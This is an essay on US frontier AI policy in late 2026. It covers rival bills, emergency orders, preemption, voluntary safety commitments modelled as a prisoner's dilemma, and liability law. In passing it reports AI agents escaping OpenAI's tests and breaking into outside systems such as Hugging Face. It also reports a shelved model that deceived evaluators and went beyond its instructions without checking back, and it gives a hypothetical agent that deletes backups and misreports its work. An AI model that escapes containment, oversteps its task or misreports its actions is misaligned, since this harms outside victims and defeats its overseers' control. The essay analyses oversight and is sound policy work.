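ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies would make this calculation themselves before releasing a dangerous model. The objection is strongest for lower-tier developers, who need no verifier, whereas a verifier would check the largest companies' work. A fixed limit on the risk to people outside the company would be a better standard for both groups, but it would raise the measurement problem again.

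The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main pressure on a careless verifier.

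Building an assessment industry from nothing may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a different proposal, observed that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warned that if developers may release their models once a deadline passes, a federal agency's mandatory test binds them only as far as the agency has the capacity to finish it in time.

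### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest remedy is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for catastrophe as SB 53.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without warning if the danger were too imminent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could continue after that only if the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

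Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day in fines, or $900 million over 90 days, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. A developer that stood to gain $100 million by ignoring the order would comply if it thought the chance of paying those fines was above about 11 per cent. A few directors might comply at much lower odds because they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

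A developer might lose a month and a half of business to a provisional order based on a weak preliminary judgement, because courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issued a final order. A judge could overturn even a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This much deference makes sense if a model may be about to attack hospitals, but it is harder to defend if the Secretary wants to punish a company for political reasons. The bill does require notice to Congress within three days, which would make such an abuse harder to hide.

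The power would probably not have stopped the tests at OpenAI. The Secretary would have needed to know about them before July 2026, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below the threshold. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very large developers have verifiers. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on a referral.

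An order is also useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that the bill would require incident reports.

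Congress could not simply pass both bills. The FRONTIER text makes the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create a second way only if it referred to that section by name.

### Investigators, whistleblowers and money

Critics of the July text found that it lacked several of the less visible parts of an enforceable duty. The Under Secretary would receive incident reports but gain no power to subpoena documents, enter premises or question engineers. A report would have to contain only the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. The Under Secretary could demand full assessment reports and the material behind them from the very large developers, which would substitute for some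 of the missing powers. With other developers, the Under Secretary would mostly have to trust the report or persuade an attorney general to sue and obtain the documents in court.

Employees could fill part of that gap. An engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a week can tell an investigator which log to ask for. The bill gives members of the public a confidential way to report a critical safety incident. An engineer could use it, but the bill would not stop the company from dismissing her afterwards. ARI criticised the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations of the new rules.

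Effective whistleblower protection would forbid retaliation, cover both contractors and employees, and override confidentiality agreements that stop people from talking to the regulator. It would also let dismissed employees sue for reinstatement and lost pay. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. The FRONTIER bill would probably leave that protection in place, because its preemption clause covers disclosure and reporting by developers and does not mention their staff. Keeping that protection would not help engineers in states without such a law.

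The new office would also need money, because fines are less likely if it starts late and understaffed, just as they are if the law has a gap. The bill authorises no budget for the Under Secretary, and the fees it creates may cover only the cost of the register. The discussion draft that preceded the bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the agency in charge. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, set up licensing for verifiers and open a secure channel for incident reports.

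### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The FRONTIER bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

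A single federal rule has advantages. The CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often obstructed legislation. During an emergency, a developer should spend its time repairing its network rather than checking three definitions of an incident. The bill would also let attorneys general enforce safety duties in the 47 states that have passed no frontier law of their own.

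The timing is harder to justify. ARI points out that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers that day. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open the channel for incident reports, so for up to six months developers might have no agency to report an escape to, though they would still have to tell the police about an imminent threat to life. Frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until March 2028. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the largest developers would not need a verifier before late August 2028.

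Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. It could also provide that the state laws revive if a court strikes down the federal duties. The July text contains neither provision.

The preemption clause on incident reporting is also broader than the federal reporting duty. The duty applies only to frontier models, but the clause covers reports about "an AI model" of any size. A developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and its home state could not require it to report them either. ARI worries that loose drafting could preempt laws that protect patients and consumers. A likely example is a state law requiring developers to report dangerous mistakes by a diagnostic model.

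The word "new" adds to the confusion, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new and that it may keep enforcing them. The sponsors plainly intended to stop that enforcement, so a court would have to choose between the wording and their intention.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The preemption clause in the July bill was a compromise that covers less state law but has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on outside audits of AI, welcomed the narrower scope. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge,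 a consumer group, called the bill the best proposal so far for moving past voluntary guardrails. Capitol Releases carried both comments.

A permanent ban on state rules would be a poor exchange for an untested federal system. States have so far moved faster than Congress, and if the federal definition of an incident or the computation threshold proved wrong, the ban would stop states from correcting it for their residents.

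### The rival proposals in December 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The summary is not enough to tell whether the changes fix the July text, because a single word like "new", or one wrong letter in a list of subsections, can decide whether a duty has a penalty.

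On the same day, representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The proposal differs most clearly from the July FRONTIER text in how it treats state law. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so California could keep stricter rules. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, as Targeted News Service reported.

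Anthropic also published its own proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where it asks governments to take legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would require independent safety tests for models above 10^25 operations if the company also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. That operations threshold is a tenth of FRONTIER's. Anthropic wants "surgical" preemption of state law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

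A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress looked weaker. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

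Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove the danger to a judge before anything stopped. This would protect developers from hasty or vindictive officials, and it need not take long, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The FRONTIER bill differs mainly in placing the burden on the developer. The model would stop first, and the developer would later have to convince a judge that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. For irreversible harm, the FRONTIER bill's approach is safer, provided that the provisional order is short.

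| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July; revised summary on 19 November | Secretary of Commerce | Displaced in three areas under the July text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Announced in July | Department of Homeland Security | Not addressed in its sponsors' announcement |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft on 2 December | An emergency power for the government | Kept as additions to a federal minimum |
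| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; under revision | A court, at the government's request | Partly displaced |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and lists it as pending there. Subramanyam had pressed for the committee to take up the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators had competing proposals, including a framework on catastrophic risk from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and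 their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

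## Whether voluntary commitments can replace binding rules

While these proposals were pending, federal oversight of AI developers rested mainly on what the developers had promised. Promises have some advantages over statutes. A company can make one within days, fit it to its own technology and go further than a legislature would. The main objection to relying on them is an argument about consent:

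1. Overseers need information that the developer holds.
2. A company bound only by its own promise can narrow or withdraw that promise.
3. Competition rewards companies that do so.
4. No outsider can then force the company to hand over information, or punish it for refusing.

If all four premises are true, the public can oversee AI companies without legislation only for as long as the companies consent.

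Even if a company kept its promises in good faith for decades, the public would still depend on its choice to do so, with or without competition. Competition gives a reason to expect that companies will abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

The premises about information and compulsion both have exceptions. Hugging Face detected the July attack without OpenAI's help. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Victims and journalists can therefore learn things that a company would rather keep private, but usually late and partly by luck. An official who wants to know what a model did during last night's test has to ask the developer.

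The law can sometimes hold a company to a voluntary commitment. A company that breaks a public promise may face a lawsuit for misleading people, and in California a large developer breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its published framework. These cases suggest that a promise is more reliable when a court can enforce it.

### Two companies and a safety test

A simple example shows how competition can undermine a promise that both sides would like to keep. Companies A and B have each promised to run a long series of safety tests before releasing a model. The figures are invented and give yearly profit in millions of dollars:

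- Each company earns 120 before safety costs if both behave in the same way.
- The tests cost a company 20.
- A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them releases sooner and takes 50 from the rival.
- Each company that skips the tests makes an accident more likely. An accident would damage trust in the whole industry, so each skipper costs both companies 30 in expected losses.

If both test, each earns 120 − 20 = 100. If only A skips, A earns 120 + 50 − 30 = 140 and B earns 120 − 50 − 20 − 30 = 20. If both skip, each earns 120 − 30 − 30 = 60.

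| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 100, B 100 | A 20, B 140 |
| A skips | A 140, B 20 | A 60, B 60 |

A earns 40 more by skipping the tests, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Each therefore skips them and earns 60, although both would have preferred to test and earn 100 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that cares about safety can end up skipping the tests, because its managers may believe they can do more good with a profit of 60 than with 20.

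Now suppose a regulator always catches a company that skips the tests and fines it 60.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 100, B 100 | A 20, B 80 |
| A skips | A 80, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

Each company now earns 20 more by testing than by skipping the tests, whatever the other company does. Both companies therefore test, neither pays a fine, and each earns 40 more than it did without the regulator. A company can thus have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as long as the regulation also binds its rivals.

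The expected fine has to exceed $40 million to change the outcome. If the chance of a fine is only 15 per cent, the fine itself would have to exceed about $267 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely change the figures in the first table.

Companies can have reason to keep their promises without the threat of fines if they compete year after year. Suppose two companies each warn that if the other ever breaks its promise, they will break their own in every later year. A company that breaks its promise gains 40 this year, then loses 40 in each year after its rival responds. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if a company values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's, which most ordinary businesses do. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to about 71 per cent.

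AI developers may not meet even the lower figure. They cannot easily observe one another's testing, and a winner-takes-all race gives them little reason to value later years. Competition therefore weakens their promises, but a damaged reputation could still deter a breach, as a fine would, if it cost the company more than 40 in lost customers and staff.

The example also leaves out harm to anyone outside the two companies. Even if both keep their promise, they may test less than the public would want.

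### How companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. Twenty companies eventually signed. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

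Researchers have scored companies on both sets of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

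| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| Typical score | Mean 53% | Median 18% |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
| Evidence used | What companies disclosed | What the frameworks commit companies to do |

The two sets of scores measure different things, so the lower figures for Seoul do not show that companies behaved worse after 2024. A low White House score also does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept a promise without disclosing it. A company could also score well for something it would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

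The results on security and on sharing information with government are more revealing. The 16 companies averaged about 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to satisfy two of the three indicators. Only two of the 16, Anthropic and OpenAI, showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models. This matters if officials depend on companies for information, as the consent argument holds.

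The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The wording was also vague. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on only 76 per cent of the scores, largely because they could not tell what some of the promises required. A company accused of breaking a vague promise can usually find a reading under which it complied.

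The Seoul pledge allows a more direct test, because it required each company to publish a safety framework. Eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by late 2025, about a year and a half after the summit, and nobody could fine them. A central part of the pledge was to define how much risk the company would tolerate, but none of the 12 that published a framework scored above 25 per cent for doing this in terms that an outsider could verify. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework, but an overseer who has only the framework cannot tell which.

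A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least some low scores therefore reflect choices about what to promise, since another company had already made the stronger commitment.

Two companies weakened their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. Its August version dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Google DeepMind had set one of its danger thresholds at AI doubling the pace of AI research, but the next version of its framework removed the number. The new version also let the company justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned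 something or lowered their standards.

Several frameworks now compare a company's models with its competitors'. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. This is reasonable for a single company, because withholding a model may achieve little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

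### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew a more important promise and explained why. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, committed it to pause developing and releasing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify competition as the main justification. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's reasoning matches that of company A in the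 payoff table, even though Anthropic had advocated such commitments more prominently than most companies.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services, were probably beyond any single company. It also complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The company had hoped that voluntary policies would prepare the way for collective rules, but most of those rules did not materialize, and it was left with expensive commitments.

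The change was less drastic than it sounds. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks from its models, including some models it uses only internally. The second version of its policy had also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones, so the commitment to pause had never been absolute. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

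Honesty about a withdrawn promise is valuable, but it doesn't restore the protection. People who had relied on the pause had no vote on the change and no right to appeal. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July, an average of about one revision every five weeks. Many of these revisions may have been improvements, and the company publishes marked-up copies that make changes easy to find. A developer whose technology changes monthly has good reason to update its policy, but the freedom to make useful corrections also allows it to weaken its commitments.

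While the policy lasted, Anthropic developed filters to comply with it that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on them. Voluntary commitments can evidently serve as prototypes for law, but legislators have to enact the parts that work before competition makes companies reconsider them.

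### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, shows that companies can agree on commitments quickly, though there may be little to back them up. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) recounts press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. President Trump and six companies signed it the following week, on 29 September.

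*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this. On paper, the first layer of the one-page accord covers escapes like the one that reached Hugging Face. The July text of the FRONTIER bill, though longer, set no containment standard for such escapes.

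Like the commitments of 2023, the accord came without penalties. It also had no timetable until early December, when the companies agreed dates that Stan lists:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
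| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim for a first compliance review by independent directors | End of January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement on 2023, but auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report. Each company sets its own minimum standards. Companies also promise only to aim for a board meeting in January, so a company that tries and fails to hold one then has not broken its promise.

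Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them and allow the public to verify them. The accord is more precise than its predecessor because it includes dates, and it fits the companies better because it concerns those that train or deploy frontier models. But it does little to help the public verify the commitments, because the published text does not require companies to release their auditors' findings.

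Participation was also optional. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both had signed in 2023. A statute would have applied to them whether or not they agreed to its terms.

Another voluntary arrangement was harder to assess because the government kept it secret. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework. Confidential reviews can be useful, particularly for dangerous findings, but outsiders could not read the review procedure, so they had to trust the government as well as the companies.

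According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Both readings fit the text, which sets no date for legislation and specifies no event that would trigger it.

### An investigating board without its own statute

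The record of the US Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that oversight without a statute can also depend on the consent of whoever runs the government. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

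The board nevertheless did valuable work. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the inquiry. The case shows that an overseer without legal powers can sometimes obtain damaging information, although Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to cooperate with the federal government, one of its largest customers.

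In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies. The department ended memberships on all its advisory committees at the same time, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The investigation stopped because an official could end it with a memo, whether or not any telephone company had asked for that. In 2023 the Biden administration had asked Congress for a law that would make the board permanent and let it demand evidence, but Congress did not pass one.

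A statute only partly protects an oversight body. In the same month, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had created, and left it without a quorum. But a later president can fill those seats without rebuilding the institution, and Congress can defend a body it has created. When Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, Congress kept funding it.

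### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence in favour of relying on companies comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

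According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks earlier in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack, to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back a larger training run until 28 August, when it judged that new security requirements had been met. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

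These decisions count against the simple version of the argument, that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI gave up a launch without a regulator's order, even though its rivals were releasing models. A safety team had evidently obtained a result that the company's leaders did not like and persuaded them to act on it. A statute might not have produced a better decision in this case.

The case proves less if the company had little to gain by going ahead. Deception and overreach make a product worse as well as less safe. For example, a customer who asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to delete the backups and then misreport what it did. The company therefore probably had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution. It would be more informative to see a company withhold a reliable and profitable model because it endangered people who were not customers.

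OpenAI was also under some legal pressure. SB 53 was in force, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the July attack. Another public failure in the autumn could have been very expensive. In the payoff table, the cost of skipping the tests may have temporarily risen above 40, though nobody knows for how long.

The public learned of OpenAI's decision to shelve the release only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Outsiders did not see the full tests, and OpenAI chose the standard that the model failed and could have chosen a lower one. Shelving a release also does not make a model safe inside the company, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

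OpenAI's decision to shelve the launch shows that a company can oversee itself well on a particular occasion. The consent argument still holds, because it concerns what the public could have done if OpenAI had decided otherwise. In September 2026, no federal official had clear statutory power to stop the launch on safety grounds. Voluntary commitments can therefore supplement binding rules and help in designing them, but the record since 2023 gives little reason to think that such commitments can replace binding rules for hazards that fall on people outside the company.

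### Objections to legislating now

Binding rules could still be a mistake if legislators wrote them badly or too soon. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that critics of AI laws often raise. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

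AI law already has examples of the first difficulty. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after chatbots became popular. California's computation threshold took effect in January 2026 and did not cover most of that year's Claude models. A legislature writing detailed containment rules in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind and might not have covered hundreds of agents working together.

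But the dilemma also applies to waiting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later, which is a reason to choose the form of a law carefully. Congress could put a lasting duty in the statute, such as reporting any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, and let a regulator update the technical details. It could also require itself to review the law after three years. Legislators in December 2026 no longer had to guess whether this hazard was real, since several companies had disclosed that their models had entered other people's computers without authorisation.

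Since George Stigler wrote about the problem in 1971, economists have warned that large firms tend to capture regulation and use it against smaller competitors. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay for a compliance department that a start-up cannot afford. It can also help write the rules, and lobbying weakened SB 53. Licensing requirements that only the existing leaders could meet would be a poor result even if they made those companies' models somewhat safer.

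Relying on a voluntary accord instead of legislation does not prevent industry capture. The head of one of the companies covered by this accord drafted it, and nobody outside the industry and the administration had a formal chance to amend it. Lobbyists also influence statutes, but bills have published texts, hearings and recorded votes, and courts can strike down abusive provisions. Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by tying legal duties to dangerous activities that most start-ups never undertake, such as testing a hacking model without safeguards.

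Many opponents of regulation worry more about China. If American companies have to stop and test while Chinese ones continue, they could lose a lead that matters for business and defence. The payoff table also applies to countries, except that no regulator can fine them. This objection is serious for any rule that would delay a whole industry for months, and such a rule would probably need an international agreement.

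The argument that binding rules would let China catch up is much weaker against modest duties. If an American developer is six months ahead, a two-week pause like OpenAI's uses up about 8 per cent of that lead, and filing an incident report uses up almost none. Pauses before every release would add up, so a legislature should consider how long its procedures take. A duty to protect weights from theft would help preserve the lead, because a foreign government that steals a model gains in a day what might have taken it months to build. China also has binding rules for public AI services, although in 2026 it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing non-binding principles that favour light regulation.

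Another objection is that governments lack the staff and expertise to regulate AI. New York City's poorly enforced hiring law is a fair example. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready. A law that nobody can enforce may even do harm if it leads the public to relax.

Voluntary oversight has the same problem. If a company volunteers its test results to an agency where nobody can understand them, the disclosure achieves nothing. Agencies also find it hard to recruit staff for powers they do not yet have. A sensible legislature would introduce the funding and the duty together, start with the few largest developers, and charge them fees to pay for specialists. The case for waiting would be stronger if governments were using the time to build capacity, but the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board reduced it.

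Law can govern AI through the people and companies that run models, since they have offices, bank accounts and data centres. The threat of prison does not deter a model, but law can require its operators to isolate a test network before the agents start. Such duties should apply early because copies of a model's weights can cross a border in minutes and agents act quickly. The agents at Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions in the time it might take a lawyer to draft a letter. Developers who work in secret, or in countries that refuse to cooperate, would remain largely out of reach.

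Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, favour light rules for reasons unrelated to these difficulties. They argue that existing laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, already cover many harms that people commit with AI, and that legislators should add rules only for specific harms those laws miss. They point to the 1990s, when the US government largely let the internet develop without special permission and a large industry grew. This approach has many advantages for ordinary uses of AI. A company selling a program that summarises meetings, for example, should not need approval from a federal agency.

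This approach works less well when people cannot see the harm coming or trace it afterwards. A badly designed website in 1996 seldom endangered anyone who had never visited it, whereas an escaped AI agent can enter the systems of an organisation that has never dealt with its developer. Cato's own test also leaves room for some legislation. No general federal law requires a developer to tell a victim that its model has broken into their systems, and that is a specific gap with recent examples.

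In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the pace at which people and organisations adapt will matter more than what the models can do. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Bommasani also worked on the study of the White House commitments, so he does not take companies' promises on trust.

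Resilience has an important advantage over rules for developers because it also protects against models that no regulator can reach. A hospital that has patched its software and kept good backups is safer from a careless American laboratory, a foreign one and an ordinary criminal. Hugging Face limited the damage from the July intrusion largely by noticing and stopping it. If a government could fund only one, better defences for hospitals and power companies might well prevent more harm than another team of inspectors.

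Voluntary commitments and binding rules support each other in practice, because defenders need information that developers hold. For example, the operators of Australia's Medicare portal might have started repairs much sooner if the law had required OpenAI to warn them promptly.

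## Whether courts and general law can fill the gap

No AI statute required OpenAI to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, but the company was still subject to general law. Negligence, product liability, public nuisance and consumer protection cover harmful conduct whatever technology a business uses, and by late 2026 claimants had sued OpenAI under all four. New legislation might be unnecessary if the threat of such lawsuits made developers careful enough.

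### What a claimant has to prove

The requirements vary between states. California's are roughly these:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm | No settled view of what careful testing involves |
| Product liability | A product was defective when it left the maker, and the defect caused injury or damage | An unreleased model may not be a product |
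| Public nuisance | The defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | A hacked server usually belongs to one company |
| Consumer protection | The business acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively | A company that promised nothing may have deceived nobody |

A negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack would depend largely on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued the company on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software tool by 26 May and took control of the tool on 26 June. It also alleges that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. If those dates are right, a jury could well find the restart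 careless.

Negligence law is less help to people who suffer only indirect losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops might have no claim for their lost sales.

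Under product liability, a claimant can win without proving carelessness. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Lawyers often plead both, and with AI they have an extra reason, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Even if courts treat chatbots as products, product liability developed for goods that a maker supplies to others, so it fits poorly when a model escapes from its developer's own test.

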